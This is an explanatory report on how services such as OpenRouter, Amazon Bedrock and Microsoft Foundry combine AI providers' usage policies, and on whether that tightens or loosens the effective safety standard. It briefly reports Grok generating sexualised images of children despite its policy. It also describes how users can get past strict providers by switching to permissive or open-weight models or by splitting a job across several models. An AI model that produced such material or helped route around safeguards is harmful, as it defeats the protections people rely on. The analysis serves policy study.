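# Whether combining many AI providers under one policy raises or lowers safety standards

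## How people reach several companies' AI models through one service

Many people who use an AI model never deal with the company that built it. They use a service that offers models from several companies under one login and often on one bill. A programmer may choose from hundreds of models in one menu, and a soldier may find three competing chatbots on an internal website. In this report, *providers* are the companies that develop the models and set the conditions for their use, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and an *intermediary* is the service through which people reach those models.

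Each provider publishes a *usage policy*, a written list of the uses it prohibits and the uses it allows only under conditions. These policies differ, so an intermediary that offers ten providers' models has to deal with ten sets of rules. It can write one policy for all the models, leave each model under its provider's rules, or do something in between. Whether combining providers this way makes practice stricter or looser across the market depends largely on what each company can do with a request.

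### The path of a request

An employee of a software firm might send a question to a model through OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) lets the firm's administrator grant or withhold particular models, cap spending and decide whether to log prompts. If the firm turns logging on, its administrators can read everything in the log. The employer can therefore set rules, monitor use and remove a user before any AI company is involved.

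Users often reach OpenRouter through an app built on it. OpenRouter counts more than 250,000 such apps. An app's developer may have separate terms and filters, and its users may never have heard of OpenRouter.

The request then reaches the intermediary. OpenRouter checks the API key, a code that identifies the paying account, and chooses where to send the request. It also screens the text for child sexual abuse material. OpenRouter can read nearly everything that passes through it, but according to its privacy documentation, by default it stores neither prompts nor responses unless the screening flags them, in which case it may hold them for human review and reporting. It does keep metadata on every request, such as its length and how long the answer took, and it sorts a small anonymous sample of prompts by topic.

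The host is the company whose servers run the model. It is often the model's developer, but not always. OpenRouter, for example, can send a request for one of Anthropic's Claude models to Anthropic, Google or Amazon. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its host may have no dealings with the developer. In that case the developer sees none of the traffic, cannot switch the model off, and can set rules only through the licence.

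At the host, the model may refuse the request because its provider trained it to refuse requests of that kind, or a classifier (a separate program that scores text for signs of misuse) may stop the exchange. The host may also keep a record, though retention varies between hosts. OpenRouter lets customers avoid hosts whose data policies they dislike.

The answer travels back along the same route. If the model returned an error or nothing at all, the enterprise customer pays nothing.

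If OpenRouter detects that a customer has broken a model's terms, or the provider reports it, either company may suspend the customer's access to that model, with or without notice. OpenRouter's contract leaves each provider with "sole control over access to its AI Model", but not over access to other companies' models. A customer whom Anthropic cuts off loses Claude but can still use the other models. A provider's ban therefore matters much less to a customer who has a dozen substitutes available through the same login. Only OpenRouter can close the whole account. Its contract allows it to do so immediately for a breach of any model's terms, but that does not show how often it does.

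### Four kinds of intermediary

OpenRouter is an aggregator, and other intermediaries divide these powers differently.

Cloud catalogues are the most conventional of these services. A cloud company that already rents out servers and storage adds a list of AI models, which customers use through their existing accounts. Amazon Bedrock, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is a large example, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out separate terms for each provider. Anthropic itself sells Claude on Bedrock. Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms, including its Usage Policy, and must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their identity and their use of the models. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the policy. For Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, AWS is the seller. Alibaba's conditions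 reach the customer only through the licence attached to each model, and Alibaba has no role in the sale comparable to Anthropic's.

Aggregators compete on how many models they offer. OpenRouter began in early 2023 and now offers models from more than 80 companies. Stripe, which processes online payments, completed its purchase of the company on November 10, 2026, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). In May, OpenRouter (2026) announced that its weekly volume had risen in six months from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By August, when it announced the sale, it was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies (OpenRouter, 2026). In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, the ten most used models alone total about 630 trillion tokens over thirty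 days, or about 21 trillion a day.

One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accounts for more than half of that total. It handled about ten times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model among the ten. Seven of the ten come from Chinese developers. Usage was different a year earlier. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's records from November 2024 to November 2025 and found that proprietary models from outside China carried 70% of the tokens on average, but open-weight models had grown to about a third of usage by the end.

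Employees of OpenRouter and of one of its investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the study behind these figures. They call the platform a representative lens on how people use language models, which seems too generous. Developers who sign up with an aggregator are presumably the most willing to switch models, and counting tokens gives great weight to cheap models that software runs in bulk. The data also leave out companies that have a single contract with one provider. Still, developers who switch are the right people to study to learn what happens when one service offers models governed by different providers' rules.

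Some apps also put several companies' models behind a single chat window or coding tool. In October 2026, Tempr, a small vendor, listed 447 models in its *AI Model Catalog* for use inside a code editor or from the command line. Users supply their own API keys and pay each provider directly, so the provider deals directly with its customers, which it might not do if the intermediary resold access. But some of the models come through OpenRouter. A request for one of those passes from Tempr to OpenRouter to a host, and each of the three can have its own rules. Tempr also sells a feature that masks secrets and personal data in prompts and answers. An intermediary can evidently alter traffic as well as read it, and the provider receives only the altered version.

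In the remaining kind, a large buyer builds a platform for its own staff. GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, joined it on August 31, 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that higher count to another senior official. The two counts conflict, and both rest on officials' remarks, but either would make this one of the largest workplace deployments of AI.

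A buyer of that size can negotiate the rules, which an ordinary OpenRouter customer cannot do. The department had planned to include Claude. Anthropic insisted on contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, the department demanded access for any use it considered lawful, and Claude stayed off the portal. A buyer with its own platform can exclude a provider that has stricter rules, while a commercial aggregator lists that provider among many others.

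### What "safety standard" can mean

People who disagree about whether intermediaries raise or lower safety standards may be measuring different things. The written usage policy is the most visible of these and the easiest to compare, but a written rule does not by itself stop people who ignore it.

*Safeguards* are the technical measures that enforce a policy while the system handles requests: refusals that a provider trains into a model, classifiers that block, and automated monitoring. Refusal training stays with the model wherever it is hosted, at least until someone retrains it, but a classifier works only if the host runs it.

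A company can also enforce the rules after a customer has broken them. If it has records and finds violations in them, it can warn the customer, report it or close its account.

One of the three can change without the others changing. The clearest example is *zero data retention*, under which nobody stores a customer's prompts and outputs once the model has answered. OpenAI normally keeps logs to watch for abuse, but it can leave out the content of customers it approves for zero data retention. Those customers then become responsible for making sure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. The usage policy stays the same and the checks on each request still run, but OpenAI has far less material for a later investigation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while the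 safety systems then compatible with zero retention judged each interaction separately. It previewed a new system meant to close that gap.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs from its most capable models "on every platform where these models are offered", including intermediaries, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. This made Anthropic better able to check how people had used the models, without requiring any change to its list of prohibited uses.

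OpenRouter shows how one service can both raise and lower safety standards. It screens for child abuse material on all models, even for customers with zero data retention, which adds a safeguard whatever the host does. It also lets customers exclude hosts in a tier called Safety Retention, where OpenRouter or the host may keep prompts and responses solely to prevent abuse. OpenRouter says requests can be stored without first being flagged, and a law firm or hospital might reasonably object to that. But customers who opt out are left with hosts that keep few past records to check for abuse, and the option is also open to customers who want to hide misuse.

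### Two hypotheses, and what a ratchet adds

One hypothesis is that intermediaries push practice toward the strictest rules. To avoid tracking dozens of policies or losing a provider whose models its customers want, an intermediary may find it simplest to adopt a *strictest common policy*, which prohibits everything that any of its providers prohibits. The rival hypothesis is that practice moves toward the loosest rules, because users can switch to whichever model permits what they want, and strict providers relax their rules as they lose users. In the extreme case, the result is a *lowest common denominator*, a policy that prohibits only what all the providers prohibit.

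Scholars of regulation have described how competition between governments can raise or lower standards. In the California effect, a strict jurisdiction's rules spread to places that did not adopt them. In the Delaware effect, jurisdictions competing for business loosen their rules.

Both hypotheses could also be true of the same intermediary. It might publish a strict policy while adding increasingly permissive models. It therefore helps to track the *effective standard*, the set of requests that users cannot get any available model to answer, regardless of the written policies. If nine models refuse a request and the tenth answers it, the effective standard is the tenth model's.

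A *ratchet* is a stronger claim than either hypothesis, because it means that standards move in one direction and are hard to move back. Both ways of combining policies imply a ratchet. Under a strictest common policy, a single provider can add a prohibition for everyone, and the prohibition disappears only when every provider that holds it has dropped it. Under a lowest common denominator, one provider's permission is enough to remove a prohibition, and restoring it requires every provider to agree.

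In real markets, providers and intermediaries can renegotiate, make exceptions or back down, so a standard that has moved a long way in one direction may still be reversible. Showing that there is a ratchet would require evidence that attempts to go back failed, or a good reason why nobody tried. Anthropic's retention rule is one small reason not to assume a ratchet. It applied on every platform from June 9, 2026, but before the end of August Anthropic had agreed to soften it for business customers who wanted zero data retention.

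## Where providers' usage policies agree and where they differ

The more providers' policies differ, the more it matters whether an intermediary enforces every provider's prohibitions or only those they all share. Comparisons since 2024 have found that the policies share a small set of prohibitions and vary widely beyond it, although some of the variation only reflects how much each company chooses to write down.

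### What developers prohibited in 2024

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers. For each developer, Klyman looked for a legally binding list of prohibited uses, first in the terms of service, then in the licence of the developer's main model, and then in any separate document that either made binding. Klyman recorded every distinct prohibition, treating two as the same only if their wording was nearly identical. This produced a list of 127 prohibited uses and a grid showing which developers named each one.

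Misinformation and harassment were the most common prohibitions, with 26 developers naming each. Twenty-one named child sexual abuse material, and the same number named privacy violations and discrimination. Only nine prohibited political content such as campaigning or lobbying, eight restricted medical advice, seven named weapons, and four prohibited content that promotes eating disorders.

Nine developers did not explicitly prohibit child abuse material, but their policies still covered it, because all 30 policies prohibited illegal content in general. More than 40 of the 127 categories covered things that may be illegal anyway, and developers with short policies rely on the law where others list specific prohibitions. Counts of explicit prohibitions therefore understate agreement about crimes. They are more informative about legal activities such as political campaigning, which a developer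 can prohibit only by naming them.

Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses, followed by OpenAI and Cohere with 46 each. Some developers named fewer than ten. Developers that released their models' weights prohibited slightly more uses on average (24.5) than those that kept them closed (20), even though they are much less able to enforce prohibitions. Klyman suggests this may be partly because a rule that a developer cannot enforce places little burden on it. Many open developers also reuse standard licences with long lists of restrictions.

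The average also leaves out open developers with no usage policy for their models. xAI had released Grok-1, and Mistral had released Mixtral-8x7B, under Apache 2.0, a common licence that does not restrict how people use the software. An intermediary that offers such a model has no prohibitions from its developer to combine with those of other developers. The policies varied so much within each group that the difference between the two averages probably does not mean much.

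Klyman also calculated how often each pair of developers agreed, meaning that both named a use as prohibited or neither did. Anthropic agreed on less than 60% of the 127 uses with each of the six other developers whose models AWS distributed at the time. Klyman concluded that AWS would have to enforce several substantially different policies.

That may overstate the difficulty. Suppose another developer listed only 15 prohibited uses, all of them among the 69 on Anthropic's list. The two policies would differ on 54 uses and agree on 57%, yet anyone who followed Anthropic's policy would also comply with the other. Usage policies prohibit actions and rarely require them, so two policies can differ greatly without contradicting each other.

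A second study, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by Zeng and colleagues, looked at broader categories. It drew on 16 policy documents from nine developers and on eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and grouped the 314 specific risks it identified into 45 categories. The study sorted the company documents into 13 sets, and only four categories appeared in every set: harassment, privacy violations, misuse of sensitive data, and a general category for other crimes. Three more appeared in all but one set, including child sexual abuse material, which Baidu's user agreement did not mention.

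Companies whose policies covered the same category did not always list the same behaviours under it. The taxonomy divides harassment into 11 types of behaviour, such as bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company named more than six. Some omissions probably reflect what a company sells. Stability AI, which is known for its image generators, was the only one to name non-consensual nudity.

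Other differences reflect national law. Only the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, prohibited disrupting the social order, "subverting state power" and undermining national unity. The Chinese government presses companies to avoid such content, which Zeng and colleagues describe as censorship. An intermediary that adopted every provider's prohibitions would have to include these, which would make its policy stricter, though few people outside China would call it safer.

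The researchers chose policies that described risks in detail and left out those of Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft as too general, so policies across the full market probably varied more than those in their sample. They also found that DeepSeek's terms for its online platform covered nearly all of the taxonomy's 17 content categories, while the licence for its downloadable model addressed only five in detail.

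### The policies in force in late 2026

Most of the policies in those studies have since changed. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025, using 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in ten, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. Only four categories had rules from all five providers: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the provider's platform.

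This comparison also makes the policies look more different than they were. It records no rule from Google against compromising computer systems, although Google's policy at the time prohibited malware and phishing. It records no rule from xAI against weapons, although xAI (2025) had prohibited developing biological and chemical weapons. The researchers took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, which may explain why they missed rules that other companies put elsewhere.

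OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from November 12, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. xAI has published its policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026) since August, and DeepSeek (2026) last revised its terms in March. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies only to that family of downloadable models. Meta has a separate policy for models served through its own Model API, according to terms that ConductAtlas recorded in August.

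| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI (SpaceXSI) | Meta (Llama 4) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Ban | Ban | No specific ban | Ban | Ban | No specific ban |
| Cyberattack | Ban | Ban | Ban on malware, phishing and disruption | Ban on hacking | Ban on malware | Ban on network intrusion |
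| Adult content | No general ban | Ban | Ban | No general ban | No general ban | Ban |
| Military or surveillance use | Ban on weapons work; approval needed for national security and police use | Ban on weapons work and on tracking people without consent | Ban on tracking people without consent | Ban on espionage and stalking | Ban on military use and espionage | No specific ban |

The six agree most where the law already applies. All of them prohibit the sexual exploitation of children, though DeepSeek words its rule more generally than the others, and all prohibit at least some forms of cyberattack. Anthropic's policy allows people to test systems for weaknesses with the owner's authorisation, and DeepSeek prohibits such testing only "without permission".

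The two gaps in the row on biological and chemical weapons are probably smaller than they look. Google prohibits instructions for making illegal or regulated substances, and DeepSeek prohibits dangerous uses that could seriously harm people's health or society. Neither company would likely accept that its policy allows someone to make nerve gas. A detailed rule still helps in less obvious cases. Anthropic, for instance, prohibits modifying a biological agent to make it spread more easily or resist treatment, and a researcher could do some of that work without planning to build a weapon.

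The six providers split evenly on adult content. Pornography involving consenting adults is legal in many countries, so a general ban on illegal content does not determine whether a provider allows it. Anthropic prohibits even erotic chat, and DeepSeek lists "sexual chatbots" as an example of prohibited content. OpenAI prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and sexual material for minors, but its policy has no general ban on sexual content for adults. xAI prohibits pornographic depictions of real people, yet Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Grok* (2026) found that Grok's companion characters took part in explicit erotic roleplay. DeepSeek is stricter than OpenAI on this subject, so a provider that is permissive on one subject may be strict on another.

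Military and surveillance rules differ the most. Meta's written policy prohibits any military use of Llama 4 that creates a risk of death or injury. Anthropic allows military customers but prohibits weapons design, running targeting software and battlefield management unless a government contract permits them. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 over a dispute about contract terms (ConductAtlas, *Change record*, 2026). xAI's policy mentions weapons of mass destruction, but not conventional weapons or military customers.

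Some of the clearest differences concern the providers' own business. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models, while DeepSeek explicitly allows it. OpenAI argues that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That is plausible, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors. An intermediary that judges which policy is strictest by counting prohibitions will count rules that serve the provider's business along with those that serve safety.

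The DeepSeek column describes the terms for people who use DeepSeek's own services. Anyone can also download its models' weights under the MIT licence, according to the blogger cncsmonster in *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, and that licence does not restrict how people use them. A company that hosts a downloaded copy can therefore offer it without DeepSeek's ban on sexual content, so the lowest common denominator of these six policies may be lower than the table suggests.

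### How the policies have changed

Since 2024, providers have both tightened and loosened their usage policies, sometimes in the same document, which suggests that competition is not pushing policies steadily in one direction.

OpenAI's revision of January 10, 2024 removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Zeng and colleagues found that the same revision dropped a rule on depicting violence but added detail about political manipulation and election interference. OpenAI has since put conditions on the work this allowed. Its current policy requires approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and refers to principles that prohibit mass domestic surveillance.

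Anthropic, one of the nine developers that prohibited political content in 2024, loosened its rules on politics in September 2025. In its *Usage policy update*, it said it would instead prohibit deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters, so that people could use its models for legitimate political discussion and research. The same update tightened the rules on cyberattacks. More than a year later, OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying, so Anthropic's decision did not quickly force its main rival to follow.

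xAI moved toward stricter rules. Its policy of January 2025 told users that they were free to use the service "as you see fit", within a short list of limits. By August 2026 that phrase had gone and the list was much longer. It now prohibits undressing real people in images, forging documents and removing embedded watermarks.

Between the two versions, Grok caused a scandal by generating sexualised images of women and children. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of at least 20,000 such images in the weeks after December 25, 2025. California's attorney general began investigating in January. The timing suggests that this pressure contributed to the new wording, though the policy contains no explanation for the change.

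Anthropic's November 2026 revision is harder to classify. ConductAtlas records new provisions on weapons development, and the policy now specifically covers targeting software and fitting weapons to drones, whereas the April wording in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) was more general. But the revision also clarifies that no industry is excluded as such, and adds a programme through which security researchers can apply for looser safeguards.

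The change that most directly affects intermediaries is in OpenAI's November revision, which requires companies to get OpenAI's approval before giving other people direct access to its models. An app does not need approval just because it uses a model to power one of its features. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists this requirement as a change, separately from the rules that OpenAI says it only clarified.

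Some apparent policy changes leave the rules the same. In 2026 Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, an article in a small newsletter, reported that Meta had deleted six prohibitions from the global terms for its AI assistant, including bans on predictive policing and on scraping faces to build recognition databases. The next issue, *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, reported six such prohibitions in Meta's global acceptable use policy. Anyone who tracked only the assistant's terms would have recorded a major loosening. Google rewrote its policy in December 2024, but its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* said the new text added no rules and did not change enforcement.

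Providers' policies also show signs of converging. In October 2025 OpenAI revised its rule on professional advice, such as legal and medical advice, and Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* notes that the revision mirrored a change Anthropic had announced in August. Both companies emphasised human oversight. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but the article also points out that California and other states had passed laws requiring licensed professionals to oversee AI in health care. Two providers subject to the same laws can end up with similar rules whether or not anyone sells their models side by side. Apart from OpenAI's new approval requirement, none of these changes has an obvious connection to intermediaries.

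A more consistent trend is that providers now write exceptions for particular customers into their rules. OpenAI's policy allows it to exempt specific partners from some prohibitions. Anthropic can write different restrictions into government contracts, and it offers adjusted safeguards to people who pass its checks for cybersecurity or life sciences work. These exceptions make it harder to say whether a policy has become stricter, because the same policy can restrict approved customers less than others. They also require the provider to know who the customer is, which it may not when a request comes through an intermediary.

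A few revisions cannot establish an overall trend, and the ones that attract attention may not be typical. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a better method. It covers 74 versions of privacy policies from 11 companies in five countries and identifies 3,463 sentence-level edits between successive versions. With a similar collection of usage policies, researchers could count how often providers add and remove prohibitions.

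### What models refuse in practice

Comparing policies cannot show the effective safety standard, which depends on what the models do. Grok's safeguards failed and it produced sexualised images of children even though xAI's policy already prohibited this, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) pointed out.

Anthropic warns users that its safeguards may block requests that do not violate its policy. Someone with a legitimate question may then have the same reason to try another provider's model as someone whose question breaks the rules.

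Measuring this requires sending the same requests to many providers' models and recording which ones they refuse. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a safety benchmark built for such comparisons. Its categories come from the taxonomy of 314 risks, so researchers can compare a model's behaviour with the prohibitions in its developer's policy. But the benchmark dates from July 2024, before any of the six policies in the table took its present form, and its original results cannot show how current models behave. A new test would need to include the open-weight models that account for so much of OpenRouter's traffic, and to run them on the hosts that people actually use, since the hosts' classifiers may differ.

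## Ways to combine several usage policies, and what each does to the standard

The same usage policies can produce very different standards depending on how an intermediary combines them. The method also determines whether adding providers makes the standard stricter or looser.

### Prohibitions as sets

Treating each usage policy as the set of uses it prohibits makes it easier to compare ways of combining policies. Suppose an intermediary offers one model from each of three providers, whose policies differ over eight kinds of use.

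| Use | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Child sexual abuse material | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| 2. Biological weapons | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| 3. Fraud | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| 4. Harassment | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| 5. Code that exploits software flaws | Ban | Ban | Allow |
| 6. Erotic fiction | Ban | Allow | Allow |
| 7. Political campaigning | Ban | Allow | Allow |
| 8. Medical advice | Allow | Ban | Allow |

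Assume for now that each provider blocks everything it prohibits and serves everything else.

A strictest common policy prohibits every use that at least one of the three providers prohibits, which here means all eight. That is stricter than any single provider's policy, since even A prohibits only seven. People using A's model could no longer ask it for medical advice, which A allows, because B prohibits it.

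A lowest-common-denominator policy is the intersection of the providers' prohibitions, which here contains only uses 1 to 4. An intermediary could hardly publish this as the only policy its customers need to follow, because A's and B's own terms would still prohibit more, and a customer who relied on the shorter list would break them. But the same standard can arise without anyone adopting it.

Under *pass-through*, each model keeps its own provider's policy. Anyone using A's model must follow A's seven prohibitions, but users can get campaign material from B or C, and exploit code from C. Only uses 1 to 4 are unavailable, because every provider prohibits them. The effective standard is therefore the intersection of the providers' prohibitions, although no provider has relaxed a rule and no user has broken one.

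This result depends on users being free to choose their model. If an employer switches off C's model for its staff, their effective standard rises to the five prohibitions that A and B share. If an app runs only on A's model, its users face all seven of A's prohibitions.

An intermediary can also set a *floor policy*, which applies to every model, and leave the providers' own policies in place on top of it. Suppose the floor prohibits child sexual abuse material, harassment and erotic fiction. Only the rule on erotic fiction changes what users can get, because all three providers already prohibit the other two. B and C allowed erotic fiction, so the floor raises the effective standard from four prohibitions to five. If F is the set of things the floor prohibits, and P_A, P_B and P_C are the sets the providers prohibit, users cannot get anything in F ∪ (P_A ∩ P_B ∩ P_C). A floor that only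 repeats what every provider prohibits may still be useful, because it gives the intermediary its own grounds for removing a customer.

Under an *override clause*, a buyer's rules take precedence over the provider's policy. If a buyer insists on access to exploit code, use 5 comes off A's and B's lists for that buyer. If it insists on any lawful use, the law replaces all three lists. A buyer that wants stricter rules hardly needs such a clause, since it can give its own staff stricter instructions.

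Real policies are more complicated than this model, and many prohibitions depend on who is asking. A provider may allow exploit code for a security team that is testing its employer's systems and prohibit it for everyone else. The model can represent this by counting the two cases as separate uses. It can also represent duties, since a rule that requires human review of hiring decisions amounts to a ban on making them without review. It works less well for vague rules, because nobody can tell in advance exactly which uses a ban on "harmful" content covers.

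### Adding a provider

Suppose a fourth provider, D, joins the original three. It prohibits child sexual abuse material and biological weapons, allows the other six uses, and also prohibits criticising a government, which none of the others prohibit. Adding D makes the strictest common policy stricter, from eight prohibitions to nine, and the lowest common denominator looser, from four to two.

Adding a provider can only enlarge a union of permitted uses or leave it unchanged, and can only shrink an intersection or leave it unchanged. The rule for combining policies therefore determines whether the standard can rise or fall as the catalogue grows, and the new provider's policy affects only how far it moves. Under pass-through, the effective standard can fall even if every provider is sincere about safety and none is trying to win customers from the others.

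The effect is largest in catalogues with many providers. With dozens of providers, a strictest common policy would include almost everything that any of them prohibits, including rules that serve a provider's business or its government. A policy limited to the rules they all share would contain very little, and it would be empty if even one model had a licence that does not restrict use, such as Apache 2.0.

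In that case, the floor contains the only written rules that users cannot avoid by switching models. If the intermediary in the example added such a model, only the three prohibitions in its floor would still apply to every model. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but its licence would not require anyone to preserve those refusals. For an aggregator with hundreds of models, its own short list of rules may therefore affect the effective standard more than most of its providers' longer policies do.

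Adding providers can move each standard in only one direction, but the change can reverse when a provider leaves. If C left the original three, the intersection would grow from four prohibitions to five, because A and B both ban exploit code. If A left instead, the union would shrink from eight prohibitions to six.

### When the permissive model is too weak

In the example so far, every model can do every task. In practice, a request succeeds only if at least one model can do the task and that model's provider permits it.

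A and B prohibit exploit code, and C allows it. Suppose C's model can write code for a well-known flaw in old software, but only A's and B's models can find and exploit a new flaw in a well-defended system. Users can get the easier exploit from C, but C's permission doesn't help them get the harder one, because C's model can't produce it and A and B still prohibit it.

Strict providers therefore have some control over the effective standard when their models are more capable, but only for tasks that need the extra capability. Almost any model can write erotic fiction, so one permissive provider with a mediocre model is enough to make it available. Attacking a hardened network or modifying a pathogen takes a much more capable model, so the rules of a few leading providers matter more for such tasks. If only A's model could do the hardest of them, A's ban alone would make those tasks unavailable.

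That control can also disappear without anyone editing a policy. If C releases a model that can find new flaws, the hard version of use 5 becomes available that day. Measuring the effective standard therefore requires testing what the permissive models can do as well as what they refuse.

Model capability also affects what a buyer can gain from an override clause. If a platform already includes C, a buyer that persuades A and B to allow exploit code gains little on easy tasks, which C's model could already do, but can now get help with hard tasks that C's model can't handle. Buyers with hard tasks therefore have the most reason to seek overrides from strict providers with the best models.

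This analysis still assumes, for simplicity, that a single model handles each task from start to finish. Someone who split a job into parts that each looked harmless might get more from several models together than any one of them would provide. The effective standard could then be looser than even the intersection.

### Which rules intermediaries use

OpenRouter's enterprise agreement of June 2026 comes close to pure pass-through. Customers must review and accept each model's terms before using the service, and they are "solely responsible" for any violation. OpenRouter's own rules prohibit illegal use, false identities and infringing other people's rights, and they protect the service itself. They don't specifically address weapons, sexual content or politics. Apart from its screening for child abuse material, OpenRouter adds little of its own to what the law already requires.

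This leaves the customer to combine the policies. A company whose software switches among twenty models must either track which rules apply to each request or tell its staff to follow the strictest rule throughout. A single strict list is much easier to explain to employees, so customers could adopt a strictest common policy internally even where the intermediary has none. Companies have little reason to publish such policies, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

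AWS has a more substantial floor. In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) prohibits seven kinds of use on all its AI services, expressly including third-party models:

- intentional disinformation or deception
- violating people's privacy, including by unlawful tracking
- depicting people's voice or likeness without their consent
- harming or abusing children
- harassing or harming people
- circumventing safety filters
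- using AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control

Customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as medical diagnoses or hiring, must also assess the risks and put human oversight and testing in place. They must tell AWS about their intended uses if it asks.

Most of these prohibitions overlap with the large providers' own policies, so they add little for someone using Claude. They matter more for models whose developers impose few conditions. The ban on circumventing safety filters is different because it supports the safeguards of whichever model the customer has chosen. The rule on weapons sets a fairly low standard, since it permits lethal uses under human control, which Meta's policy for Llama 4 does not.

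Above the floor, each model's own terms apply, and Anthropic's are hard to override. In the version that AWS publishes for Bedrock, Anthropic can update the terms on 30 days' notice, but any other change requires a written amendment that both sides sign. A buyer cannot replace Anthropic's rules just by putting its own in a purchase order.

DataRobot, which sells software for building and running AI applications, uses a pass-through policy. Users must follow the terms for the product they are using, as if they had obtained it directly from its provider. DataRobot (2026) can look like a strictest common policy because tables of links to other companies' terms fill most of its 42 pages, but users do not have to obey all of these terms at once.

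DataRobot also sets its own minimum standard, which is stricter than AWS's in some respects. For example, users may not upload sexually explicit material. They must also avoid the practices that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits, such as scraping facial images and inferring emotions at work. DataRobot does not limit this rule to users in Europe.

The tables show that a DataRobot user who reaches Claude through Anthropic must follow DataRobot's rules and Anthropic's, while one who reaches it through Bedrock must also follow AWS's. For DeepSeek-R1 on Bedrock, DataRobot lists AWS's policies and the permissive MIT licence, so most of the restrictions come from the intermediaries, DataRobot and AWS. Each company in the chain can add prohibitions, but a user with several routes to the same model can choose the one with the fewest sets of rules.

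Keeping such a list accurate is evidently difficult. DataRobot's link to the provider's safety documentation for Claude on Microsoft's cloud leads to an OpenAI page about GPT-5.4. If a company that maintains 42 pages of terms makes such mistakes, a customer who has to track the same terms alone will probably miss a lot.

*Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that in June of that year Microsoft extended its AI code of conduct to every model that customers deploy through Foundry, its AI catalogue, including third-party models with their own licences. The code, which sets minimum rules for customers, had previously covered only Microsoft's own AI services and a group of models that it sold directly. Microsoft can suspend the service if a customer breaks the code. This is a clear case of an intermediary tightening the rules for many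 providers' models at once.

How much it tightened them is harder to judge. As it stood in July 2025, Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* prohibited any use that could "inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Read literally, that could cover many ordinary uses, so how strict the minimum standard is in practice depends on how Microsoft interprets the wording.

Microsoft leaves the model's own licence in force for third-party models in its catalogue that it does not sell itself. It adds the developer's terms to some of those it does sell. Grok comes with xAI's acceptable use policy, which xAI has the right to enforce even though Microsoft is the seller. Llama comes with a ban on uses related to the military, nuclear industries or espionage that risk death or injury. xAI's policy has no general ban on military use, so a defence contractor might be able to use Grok for work that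 Llama's terms prohibit, as long as Microsoft's code of conduct allowed it.

In 2024, Klyman found it unclear how far providers' deals with distributors changed their usage policies. Microsoft's terms also provide evidence on this question. Its terms for Grok on Foundry include xAI's whole policy, but its terms for the Llama and Mistral models it sells contain a few restrictions of their own and do not mention either developer's usage policy. For Mistral's models on Bedrock, however, DataRobot lists Mistral's full usage policy. A provider's rules can evidently change from one catalogue to another, and pass-through may carry over only part of a policy.

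An intermediary's rules may even replace the provider's. For OpenAI's proprietary models on Microsoft's cloud, including GPT-6 Astra, DataRobot lists Microsoft's terms but not OpenAI's usage policies. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) does the same, and lists OpenAI's policy only for a feature that uses OpenAI's own service. Both lists could be incomplete, but if they are right, the same model comes with different prohibitions depending on who sells it, and the standard could rise or fall.

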